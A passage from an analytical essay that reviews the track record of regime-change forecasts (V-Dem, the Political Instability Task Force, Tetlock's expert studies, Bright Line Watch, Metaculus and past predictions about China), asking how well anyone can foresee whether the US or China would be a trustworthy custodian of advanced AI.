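The United States was not in the top ten either, and V-Dem published the country's exact risk only on an interactive map. We learn little from a typical country's score, because for most countries the model does little more than repeat the base rate. In *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, a post on Nicaragua, Ferrari (2020) called a 10 percent risk significant because three-quarters of the model's scores lay between 3.8 and 5.6 percent. V-Dem also warns that the models are too complex to show which variables drive a forecast, so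 a reader cannot check the reasons for a low score.

V-Dem downgraded the United States to an electoral democracy in its data for 2025, which counts as an adverse regime transition. The project's last forecasts cover 2022 and 2023, so they cannot be tested against this event. The model cannot forecast a decline in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, because all three are already in the lowest category.

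A second tool, described on V-Dem's *2022-2023 Forecasts* page, partly fills this gap by estimating the chance of a substantial improvement or decline in each of six areas, including elections, the media and civil society. Its "governing" area covers whether courts and the legislature can hold the executive to account and oversee the security services. That is close to the answerability condition for trustworthy custody, and a country can improve or decline in this area without changing category. But these forecasts also look only two years ahead and stop at 2023.

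### The Political Instability Task Force

The US Central Intelligence Agency funded an older project, the Political Instability Task Force, whose best-known model uses four variables instead of 400. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues built it using a method from medical research, which they describe in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable, then compared the four countries as they had been two years before the outbreak. Instability meant civil war, mass killing by the state, or an adverse regime change, usually a fall of at least six points on Polity's scale within three years.

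The four variables are:

- the type of regime, in five categories
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority

Goldstone and colleagues tried many other variables, including income, inequality, oil exports and ethnic diversity, but none was significant once these four were in the model. The model classified just over 80 percent of cases correctly when the cut-off was set to make false alarms and missed cases equally common. For adverse regime changes alone, it classified about 88 percent correctly.

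Regime type mattered most. Full autocracies, such as China, were stable, and so were full democracies, which included every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The least stable type was a partial democracy with factionalism, meaning sharply polarised competition between blocs that refuse to compromise. Its odds of instability were 37 times those of a full autocracy and about 14 times those of a full democracy. A coding decision alone, such as Polity's disputed downgrade of the United States in 2020, could therefore change the country's forecast enormously.

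A regime can also survive what this model counts as instability. The task force lists three episodes of instability in China, starting in 1956, 1966 and 1988, and the Communist Party stayed in power through all of them.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested how well an analyst could have used the model between 1995 and 2004. They ranked every country each year using the model fitted only to earlier data. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 18 happened in countries the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. This was a good result, but the test was not completely fair because they had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003.

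*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model's accuracy had peaked in that same decade and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which took place in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. An analyst assessing the model in 2005 would have seen an excellent record just before its accuracy fell.

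### Monthly forecasts from a longer history

One way to address the shortage of cases is to use older data. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* presents models trained on more than 230 years of history and over 2,000 regime changes. The models estimate monthly risks of breakdown for every country over the next three years, with separate estimates for coups, self-coups, popular uprisings, and liberalisation led by the rulers themselves.

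Separating the four helps in comparing custodians. A self-coup, in which a sitting leader seizes more power, is close to what critics of racing fear in the United States. For China, a forecaster would care more about liberalisation from above, the kind of exit that has most often led to democracy. Djuve's conference abstract calls the models "high-performing" but gives no accuracy scores, so we can't yet compare them with V-Dem's.

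The longer history, with its two thousand regime changes, provides far more examples of rare events than the data since 1970, but many of those changes happened to monarchies and military governments in poor agricultural societies. If Bowlsby and colleagues are right that the causes of instability shift within decades, including cases from the 1820s could make a model's forecasts worse as easily as better.

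### Why good rankings still give false alarms

A model can rank countries well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Let b be the base rate, c the share of true cases that the model catches, and f the share of stable cases that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged countries that suffer the event is

b × c / [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

At a base rate of 4 percent, 40 of every 1,000 cases suffer the event. If a model catches 70 percent of true cases and flags 15 percent of stable ones, it would flag 28 of those 40 and 144 of the 960 stable cases. The 70 and 15 percent figures are illustrative, not V-Dem's results. Of the 172 flagged cases, only 28, or about 16 percent, would suffer the event.

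The warning is still informative, because a flagged country's risk is four times the base rate, while an unflagged country's is only 1.4 percent. But treating every flagged government as a future autocracy would be wrong about five times in six.

The same arithmetic applies to the real tests. The middle row below uses the task force's riskiest fifth of countries, and the last row uses V-Dem's top ten.

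| Test | Base rate | True cases caught | Stable cases flagged | Flagged cases that suffered the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 4% | 70% | 15% | 16% |
| Task force, 1995–2004 | 1.7% | 86% | 19% | 7% |
| V-Dem, 2017–2018 | 8.3% | 36% | 3% | 50% |

The task force's model correctly flagged 18 outbreaks but also raised 233 false alarms. V-Dem's list had only five false alarms because it was so short, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the true cases. An analyst can choose a point between these extremes by moving the cut-off, but needs a better model to reduce both kinds of error at once.

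The right cut-off depends on what the forecast is for. An aid agency can tolerate many false alarms if it responds to a warning only by looking more closely. A false alarm or a missed regime change would do much more harm if a government were using the forecast to decide whether to race against another country or share AI chips with it.

### From two years to twenty

Two-year forecasts work partly because much of what affects the outcome has already happened. A forecast for 2028 can use measurements from 2026, but a forecast for 2046 made the same way would need measurements from 2044, which the forecaster would have to predict first. In the task force's model, the most important of these is regime type, which is close to what the forecaster is trying to predict.

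The longer a country's risk stays high or low, the more of the model's two-year skill carries over to longer forecasts. The next table extends the illustration to ten successive two-year periods. In one version, every country keeps its present risk, and in the other, each returns to the 4 percent base rate after the first two years.

| Country | Chance of the event in 2 years | In 20 years, if risks persist | In 20 years, if risks return to 4% |
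|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16% | 83% | 42% |
| Not flagged | 1.4% | 14% | 32% |

If risks persist, the flag is very informative about the next twenty years. If they return to average, the two groups end up only ten percentage points apart, even though the flagged group began with a risk eleven times as high. The truth is probably in between, because income and infant mortality change slowly while polarisation and leaders can change quickly. When Goldstone and colleagues forecast four years ahead instead of two, their model's accuracy fell from just over 80 percent to 75 percent. That loss is mild, but we can infer little from it about accuracy twenty years ahead.

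Researchers also cannot learn much by testing a twenty-year model on the past. The data since 1970 contain only two separate twenty-year periods, and even Djuve's 230 years of data contain only eleven. Each period includes many countries, but they all live through the same wars and crises, so they are not independent tests of the model.

The training data also lack the cases of most interest, which are collapses of old, rich democracies. V-Dem noted in its 2019 report that scholars used to think liberal democracies were almost immune to regime change, and that none had broken down in the previous ten years. A random forest predicts by averaging what happened in similar past cases. If no old, rich democracy in its data has collapsed, it cannot learn what precedes such a collapse. A regression can estimate the risk, but only by extrapolating, as Treisman's does for the United States. With either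 method, a low estimate partly reflects the lack of examples.

Rich democracies fail so rarely that it could take centuries to observe enough failures to train a model.

### Projections to 2050 and beyond

A few researchers have nevertheless projected the quality of government several decades ahead, mostly for work on climate change. Climate researchers use five scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe how population, income, education and institutions might develop. Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues added numerical projections of governance to these scenarios in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*.

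They took the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine surveys and expert ratings of corruption, the rule of law, political stability, citizens' voice and similar matters. Using data from 173 countries from 1995 to 2015, they estimated how the combined score moves with income per head, the share of people with higher education, and the gap in schooling between men and women. They then inserted the values each scenario already contained for those three variables.

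In the pessimistic "rocky road" scenario, with slow development and rivalry between regions, 30 percent of the world's people still live under weak governance in 2050, meaning governance below that of the median country in 2015. In the middle scenario, about 1.5 billion people in some 40 countries do. In the "green road" scenario of rapid, sustainable development, almost nobody does.

These conditional projections show what governance might look like if incomes and schooling follow a given path. Andrijevic and colleagues don't assign a probability to any path or claim that the three variables cause good government. The scenario descriptions already assume effective institutions in the "green road" scenario and ineffective ones in the "rocky road" scenario, so some of the contrast between the results reflects those assumptions.

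For rich countries such as Germany and Japan, projected scores stay high in all five scenarios. The same equation would be unlikely to project an American decline, since incomes and education levels in rich countries seldom fall for long. Yet V-Dem's score for American democracy fell sharply in 2025, although neither income nor education had collapsed. This does not directly refute the projection, because V-Dem's index measures something narrower than the governance indicators do, but an equation with three slow-moving variables cannot predict this sort of change.

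The equation predicts that China's combined score will rise as the country grows richer and better educated. But that score combines citizens' voice with the government's effectiveness, so a government can raise it by getting better at carrying out its own decisions. A government that became more effective while still answering to nobody could be a more dangerous custodian.

Some researchers in this field acknowledge that politics is a weak point. Andrijevic (2023) wrote that the scenarios were not designed to capture rapid political deterioration, such as that during and after a war, and that the projections may therefore be too optimistic. *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, by Xexakis, Spatharidou and Bala, compared the scenarios' numbers with their storylines and found that the two diverge on democratic principles.

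Other long projections assume a path for democracy instead of predicting one. The Institute for Security Studies' *The future of democracy in Africa*, which runs to 2070, assumes either a wave of democratisation or a retreat from democracy, then estimates the effect on economic and human development.

Researchers have checked very few long forecasts against events. The political scientist Håvard Hegre and his colleagues published predictions of armed conflict for 2010 to 2050. Well before a quarter of that period had passed, Bowlsby and colleagues found problems with the predictions similar to those in the task force's model.

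A ten-year forecast based on population ages did better at first. The theory was that countries become more likely to gain and keep political freedom as their populations grow out of a youthful phase. According to New Security Beat, the forecast singled out two regions for 2010 to 2020, one of them coastal North Africa, where Freedom House then rated only Morocco even "partly free". Most specialists on the region dismissed the forecast, but in 2014 Tunisia became "free", the only one of the region's five countries to do so. Tunisia's president seized power in 2021, so a prediction made in 2010 that the country would be free would have been right after ten years but wrong after fifteen.

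## How accurate experts are over five to twenty-five years

Statistical models of regime change have hardly any track record beyond a few years, but a small group of experts has one for forecasts of up to twenty-five years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting their forecasts about world politics in the 1980s and scored them as the dates came due.

### Tetlock's first study

Tetlock reported his main results in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, according to Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock asked them about countries inside and outside their speciality. For each question they divided ten points among three possible futures, such as a ruling party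 losing its majority, keeping it or strengthening it.

He scored two skills separately. Calibration error measures how far an expert's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is large if events the expert calls 80 percent likely happen only half the time. Discrimination measures how well the expert separates the events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

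Uncertainty here is the score a forecaster would get by answering every question with the actual base rate of such events. An expert therefore beats the base rate only if their discrimination is larger than their calibration error.

Luke Muehlhauser reproduces the scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review he wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The last column below is discrimination minus calibration error.

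| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Gain over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 1–2 years ahead | 0.023 | 0.027 | +0.004 |
| Specialists, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 0.026 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| Non-specialists, 1–2 years ahead | 0.024 | 0.023 | −0.001 |
| Non-specialists, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 0.020 | 0.021 | +0.001 |

A calibration error of 0.023 means that the specialists' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average. A discrimination score of 0.027 means that they predicted about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes. They knew something about which outcomes were more likely, but lost nearly all the benefit because their probabilities were wrong, often through overconfidence. When forecasting three to five years ahead, they were no more accurate about the countries they specialized in than non-specialists were.

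How experts thought predicted their accuracy better than what they specialised in. Tetlock found that "foxes", who piece together many small ideas, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent.

The book found that experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy and the economy, which is a much harder standard than random guessing. Many people took it to mean that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say the book did not show this in their 2024 follow-up, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

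Tetlock's book also did not show that forecasting is hopeless after five years. He wrote in 2015 that accuracy in the study "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser points out that the decline in the scores is fairly small. By 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts and no twenty-five-year forecasts had come due.

For less stable countries, Tetlock asked experts whether the basic character of the regime would change within five or ten years, and whether it would move towards more or less political freedom. This is close to the question that matters for custody of advanced AI. But the scores above combine these answers with those on taxes, inflation and elections, so we can't tell how well experts predicted these changes.

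### Forecasts that took twenty-five years to check

The follow-up scores two sets of longer forecasts that Tetlock had collected as a sideline. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare itself one and conduct at least one verifiable test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

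Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if the topic was a large part of their professional work. They had four proliferation experts in 1988, eleven in 1997, and nine experts on borders. The non-experts were well-educated generalists, including specialists in other subjects. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Question | Events that happened | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
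|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecast is hard to beat because it uses the true frequency of events, which nobody could have known in advance. Even so, proliferation experts' forecasts had half its error at 25 years. On average, they gave a 72 percent chance to the countries that went nuclear and 9 percent to those that did not, compared with 52 and 13 percent for non-experts. When experts put a country's chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts.

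Experts were no more accurate than non-experts at forecasting border changes. Both groups beat the base rate by about a third at ten years but by only about an eighth at twenty-five. In the twenty-five-year forecasts, experts had given the changes that happened an average chance of 37 percent, compared with 41 percent from non-experts.

Most forecasters also raised their probabilities too slowly as the period grew longer. Someone who sees a steady 10 percent risk in every five years should give a 41 percent chance over twenty-five, because the risk compounds. Among people whose five-year forecast was at least 10 percent, most gave long-range forecasts below the compounded figure. Proliferation experts came closest to that figure. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy in both fields, especially at twenty-five years, because individual errors partly cancelled out.

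### How much can 47 people show?

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their data. They chose events that change slowly, to give forecasters a "sporting chance". The samples were tiny, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. The scale ran from 0 to 1 in tenths, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to round it down to zero. As a result, 65 percent of answers were zero.

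The rounding does little harm to Brier scores, but a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible that then happens, so Tetlock and colleagues had to replace each zero with 1 percent before using it. This difference matters for AI custody because a forecaster who dismisses a small risk of dictatorship can have an excellent Brier score until one occurs.

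The proliferation result also depends on very few events. Across the two surveys, only five of the 42 questions had the answer yes after 25 years, and all five concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. A little bad luck could also have changed the scores. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the non-experts put it at 13 percent. No one used them, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73.

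Sceptics of long-range forecasting think the exercise was too easy. They argue that anyone who read the newspapers in 1997 could have ruled out proliferation by Sweden and Brazil, and that the proliferation experts were lucky to have assumptions that suited a calm period. More than half the questions were about borders, where expertise did not improve accuracy.

The optimists reply that the experts kept their advantage on the hard cases. The experts did better than non-experts on the three countries that went nuclear, even when Tetlock and colleagues added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. A forecaster could score well on only the countries that went nuclear by giving every country a high probability, but the experts also gave lower probabilities to the countries that did not. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that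 North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

The optimists have the stronger case, though only for a modest claim. The study refutes the view that nobody can forecast anything in world politics twenty-five years ahead, but it gives no reason to expect the same success on a different kind of question, as the result for borders shows.

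### Are regimes more like bombs or borders?

In the follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues asked about nuclear proliferation and borders but not regimes, so we have to judge which of the two topics is the better guide. If forecasting regimes is like forecasting proliferation, a good China specialist should be able to say something useful about China's government in 2050. If it is like forecasting borders, the specialist will do little better than the base rate and no better than an educated outsider.

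A government that wants a nuclear bomb usually needs many years, as well as trained engineers and reactors or centrifuges, which foreign intelligence agencies watch for. The motive also tends to last, since a country's worst enemies seldom change between decades. An expert who knew which states had weapons programmes and felt threatened already had most of the information needed for a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the answers to about four simple questions might reproduce the experts' forecasts.

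Borders depend more on wars, popular movements and the decisions of particular leaders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 under Vladimir Putin. In 1997 he was not yet president, and few foreign experts would have predicted that he would be. Regimes are also hard to forecast because they depend on future leaders, and a ruler can close a parliament without years of visible construction. Experts in Tetlock's first study also had trouble predicting changes of leader.

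Like proliferation, regime survival can be predicted partly from things that change slowly, such as income, the age of a democracy and the type of autocracy. But a base rate can already include these. To do better than the base rate, a specialist has to know something more, and the border forecasts suggest that such knowledge adds little accuracy in forecasts twenty-five years ahead.

A party regime with a 3 percent risk of ending each year has a 47 percent chance of lasting twenty-five years, and a forecaster who gives that figure has an expected Brier score of 0.25. An improvement of an eighth would lower the score to 0.22. A forecaster could do roughly that well by sorting party regimes into a safer half, with a 64 percent chance of lasting, and a riskier half, with a 30 percent chance. This would be useful but would leave great uncertainty about any one country. The outlook is better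 at ten years, since even the border forecasters had a third less error than the base rate.

### Why other old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence in the many long-range forecasts that governments, companies and think tanks have published since the 1960s. He learned very little from them. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study, with a target of at least 400 forecasts, but it was also difficult to learn from.

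Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. A forecaster in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check.

Even precise forecasts can be scored incorrectly. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The commissioned study marked it as wrong by thirteen years, because the stations already had those antennas in 1972 and the study's method treated every forecast as a guess about when something would first happen. People scoring many forecasts about regimes can similarly confuse "China will be an autocracy in 2040" with "China will become an autocracy in 2040."

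Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Unless forecasts are also compared with a simple method, such as using a base rate or assuming that a trend will continue, a high success rate may only mean that the forecasters chose easy questions.

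Better methods have so far produced evidence mainly about short periods. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project asked thousands of volunteers precise questions and called the most accurate of them superforecasters. Most of its forecasts looked one to six months ahead. According to Muehlhauser, a little over a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance at picking the right side, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at four months. Muehlhauser thinks superforecasters' accuracy might decline fairly slowly over longer periods, but the project could not show this.

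### What forecasters expect in the United States

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that has surveyed academics about American democracy since 2017, has the largest set of current expert forecasts. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) surveyed 568 political scientists in July. They chose which of four descriptions best fits the United States now, then estimated the probability that each would fit best in 2032.

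| Political system | Experts who say it fits now | Average probability for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on power | 3% | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, only moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections, weak checks | 41% | 27% |
| Leaders cannot be voted out and face no real checks | 1% | 8% |

The last two rows add up to a 35 percent chance that American elections will not be free and fair in 2032. Because 42 percent of the experts think elections are already unfair, this figure is not the risk of a future breakdown. On average, the experts expect a slight recovery, along with a larger risk of something much worse.

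The experts' 8 percent in the bottom row matters most for the condition on removal. Treisman's estimate for 2016, a 1 in 3,000 chance per year, would imply only a 0.2 percent chance of any breakdown over six years. A few very alarmed respondents may have pulled the experts' average up, and Bright Line Watch corrects some of its other expert forecasts because past ones were too pessimistic. But even a tenth of the experts' figure would be four times Treisman's.

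The experts' forecasts also depend heavily on who wins the 2028 presidential election. They now rate American democracy at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. For 2032 they expect 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican whom Donald Trump has not endorsed wins, and 49 if Trump has endorsed the winner. The 23-point gap between the highest and lowest forecasts is larger than the range of their ratings since 2017, which have stayed between 53 and 70. If they are right, forecasting whether the American government will be a trustworthy custodian in the early 2030s depends largely on forecasting the 2028 election, and Tetlock found that experts struggle to beat base rates when they forecast changes of leader.

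Metaculus, a site where volunteers post probabilities without betting money, has questions about more distant dates. Several use the Economist's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 and treats those above 6 as democracies. By February 2025, 54 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020). Their median forecast was 7.2. They gave a 25 percent chance to a score below 6.44 and a 7 percent chance to one below 5, which implies a chance between 7 and 25 percent that the country would not count as a democracy in 2040.

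A month earlier, in Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index*, 33 forecasters had put the probability of this happening by 2040 at 30 percent. That is inconsistent with the later forecast, which implies a roughly 40 percent chance that the score will be below 7 in 2040 itself. The chance of it dropping below 7 at any point by then should be at least about as high. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the mismatch shows how unsettled a small crowd's views about a distant year can be.

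Forecasts became gloomier during 2025. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected several as they stood on October 8. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance to "The US won't be a democracy by 2030". Manifold users, who bet play money, gave a 61 percent chance that V-Dem would still class the country as a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term. V-Dem withdrew that status five months later, in its data for 2025, although the country could regain it before the term ends.

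In a comment on the post, a former top trader on Manifold warned against taking such prices literally. Suppose a market gives an event a 5 percent chance and a trader thinks the truth is 1 percent. To bet against it, the trader must pay 95 cents to win 5, and may have to wait four years for the payout. That return, about 1.3 percent a year, is lower than the interest on a savings account, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Long-dated markets therefore tend to overstate small risks and understate near-certainties. Metaculus avoids this problem because its forecasters do not tie up money, but they have less to lose from a careless answer.

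For shorter periods, Metaculus and Bright Line Watch have built a Democracy Threat Index, which is the average probability of 39 observable events over a two-year period (Metaculus, 2025). Several of the questions would work equally well for AI custody, such as whether courts refer officials for contempt after the government defies an order. By July 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch was tracking for 2025–2026 had happened.

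One reader of the post objected that the list was not neutral, because left-leaning academics had chosen events they expected from this administration and left out abuses more typical of Democrats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* takes a similar worry seriously, and adds that comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the organisers wrote the questions in 2025. Changes in the forecasts for a fixed set of events are easier to trust. The expected level for 2027–2028 peaked at 47 percent in late 2025 and then fell to 39 percent, which suggests forecasters became less worried after the off-year elections went smoothly.

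### What forecasters expect in China

Public forecasts about China are fewer, and fewer people contribute to them. By October 2024, 24 people had answered Metaculus' question *Will the Communist Party of China continuously control the Chinese government*. They gave the party a 25 percent chance of ruling without interruption until 2100. If the risk is the same every year, that forecast implies a 1.8 percent chance of losing power each year and a 58 percent chance that the party will still be in power after thirty years.

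A year later, 91 forecasters had a median of 2094 for Metaculus' *When will China officially cease to be a socialist state?* (2021). On another question, 41 forecasters expected the Economist to rank China as a democracy in 2084, with a one-in-four chance of this happening by January 2055. The two forecasts are compatible, even though they put democracy ten years before the end of official socialism. India's constitution calls the country socialist, and a democratic China might keep the word too.

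These forecasts agree well with the historical rates. The hazard of 1.8 percent is almost the same as the 1.9 percent for revolutionary regimes more than forty years old, and the 25 percent chance of democracy within thirty years is near the middle of the 12 to 40 percent range for party regimes. This agreement is weak confirmation because good forecasters probably started from similar rates. The question about socialism stays open until December 31, 2199, so the people answering it can't expect to live to see their scores.

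None of these questions is about how a Chinese government will behave. A forecaster could ask whether China will hold more than 100,000 people in political detention in 2035, or use force to take territory by then. Those questions would be more relevant to whether China would be a trustworthy custodian than the question of when it will remove a word from its constitution.

### Can AI forecast better?

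Mantic, a forecasting system built on large language models, and the Metaculus crowd both predicted how Bright Line Watch's experts would rate American democracy at the end of 2025. The crowd expected 50 and Mantic expected 52. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the experts' rating was 60 in late December. It dropped to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

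The AI's forecast was closer than the human crowd's, but both were too pessimistic. Predicting no change from September's rating of 54 would have been more accurate than either, whichever of the two later ratings we use. For the end of 2026, the Metaculus crowd predicts 51, while Mantic and a second AI forecaster, FutureSearch, both predict 56.

These comparisons cover one type of question over a period of months, and a Metaculus crowd is not a team of superforecasters, so we cannot tell from them whether AI now matches the best human forecasters, even on short-term questions. A two-point lead on one question could easily be luck.

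AI forecasters have no track record over ten or twenty-five years because the language models they use have existed for only a few years. Testing them on past events is difficult because a model trained on text about the fall of the Soviet Union cannot show how well it would have forecast that event in 1985. A fair test would need a model trained only on text written before the forecast date, and there is much less of that text. More capable systems may well find patterns that human experts have missed, but nobody can check ten-year forecasts made now until 2036, by which time some government may already control advanced AI.

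## Past predictions about the regimes of great powers

Scholars, journalists and officials have often made the kind of prediction that the race argument depends on, and some were precise enough to check.

### Three forecasts about China

In 1996 Henry Rowen, a professor of public policy at Stanford University, predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015. He had noticed that richer countries tend to be freer, except those that depend on oil. In a short version of his argument published by the Hoover Institution, he expected China's income per head to reach $7,000 by 2015. Its freedom score would then be about 33 out of 100, the level Taiwan had in 1984. He also gave the forecast a checkable form, predicting that Freedom House would rate China at least "partly free" by 2015.

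Rowen later corrected a calculation and moved the date to 2020 in *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001). *When Will the Chinese People Be Free* (2007) returned to 2015 and added that China would be fully "free" by 2025. Freedom House rated China "not free" in 2015, 2020 and 2025.

Rowen underestimated China's economic growth. In 2001 he assumed that its income per head would grow by 4.5 percent a year and pass $7,500 in 2020. It grew about twice as fast, which would have taken it past that level around 2010. His mistake was therefore to expect that higher income would bring freedom. His evidence was that, oil states aside, all 31 countries above $7,500 in 1998 were at least partly free. But a comparison of countries in a single year cannot show how a one-party state changes as it grows richer. He also cited Przeworski's finding that democracy is "impregnable" in rich countries, but that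 finding is about whether democracies survive, not whether dictatorships become democracies.

Chin (2018), in *The Longest March*, reran Rowen's model and found that it predicts democracy in China no earlier than 2030 to 2035. If that is right, Rowen claimed more than his method supported, and the method has not yet been fully tested.

Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in China, looked at many of the same changes and predicted collapse. In *Chang's Reply* (2001), he wrote that it would come "within a decade and maybe within five years". He expected foreign competition to cause turmoil once China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). He also thought the party would mishandle its coming change of leaders, and that protesters would organise by text message, as they had in the Philippines that year. Instead, the economy boomed after China joined, and the party changed leaders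 in 2002 without a split. According to Wikipedia's *The Coming Collapse of China*, Chang admitted his mistake at the end of 2011 but said he was off by only one year; the party also survived 2012.

Chang gave no probability. If he meant 90 percent, his Brier score is 0.81. Someone who applied the 3 percent annual failure rate for party regimes would have put the chance of collapse within ten years at 26 percent and scored 0.07.

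Rowen and Chang made different predictions, but both thought that open markets and modern communications would loosen the party's hold on power. Averaging their forecasts would not have helped much, because both were wrong in the same direction.

In the Los Angeles Times' *The three futures of China* (February 2007), the journalist James Mann argued that continued one-party rule was perhaps the most likely future for China, rather than gradual liberalisation (the "Soothing Scenario") or collapse (the "Upheaval Scenario"). He thought the new urban middle class, which others expected to demand democracy, had more to lose from political change than any group outside the party. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) quotes him asking what would happen if China were still a one-party state in twenty-five or thirty years. That extends the forecast to the 2030s, and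 it has been right so far.

Other forecasts had no date. *Is China Cracking Up* (Levine 2015) quotes the China scholar David Shambaugh's claim that "the endgame of communist rule in China has begun". The party still rules eleven years later, but an endgame can last a long time, so nobody can score this forecast. *A Little Leap Forward*, a ChinaFile review of a book that predicted a democratic China, criticized China-watchers for their "deplorable record". The reviewer then bet on quasi-democracy, a military coup or both, and China has had neither.

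### What American officials predicted in 2000

Rowen used his forecast to argue that the United States should give China permanent normal trading status and help it join the WTO. He described this as a bet that a rich China would become democratic. Four years later, President Bill Clinton asked Congress for the same trading status. Many critics now say that American policy rested on a prediction that China would become democratic, and that the prediction failed.

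Clinton's best-known speech on the subject, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000), mixed several kinds of claim.

| What Clinton said | Kind of claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China would have over 20 million internet addresses by the end of the year | Dated prediction | Right, judging by the number of users |
| The state would stop being everyone's employer and landlord | Prediction without a date | Largely right |
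| Economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand" | Prediction without a date | Wrong so far |
| WTO membership would improve China more than rejection would | Comparison with a path not taken | Nobody can check |
| Membership did not guarantee political reform | Hedge | Compatible with any outcome |

A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had said more modestly that nobody knew what China would look like in two decades. Yet in the same speech he said that the internet was "inevitably" an instrument of liberty, and that it would be one in China too if America kept reaching out.

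*The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (Johnston, 2019) argues that critics of engagement misrepresent what officials predicted. By Johnston's account, officials predicted that trade would make Chinese society more liberal, with more choice over jobs and ways of life and more pressure on the government to respond. They did not predict that the government would yield to that pressure. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that progress on political rights was "by no means inevitable", and George W. Bush said in 1999 that there were "no guarantees". Johnston thinks the prediction about society was fairly accurate, because surveys find more liberal views among young, educated city-dwellers and people with ties abroad.

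MacroPolo's *Matters of Record* (2019) supports him with a study of Clinton's four main speeches on China and seven National Security Strategies. The strategies sought progress on human rights in China but did not mention making it a democracy. The speech in the table was the most sweeping of the four, and Clinton gave it when he needed votes in Congress.

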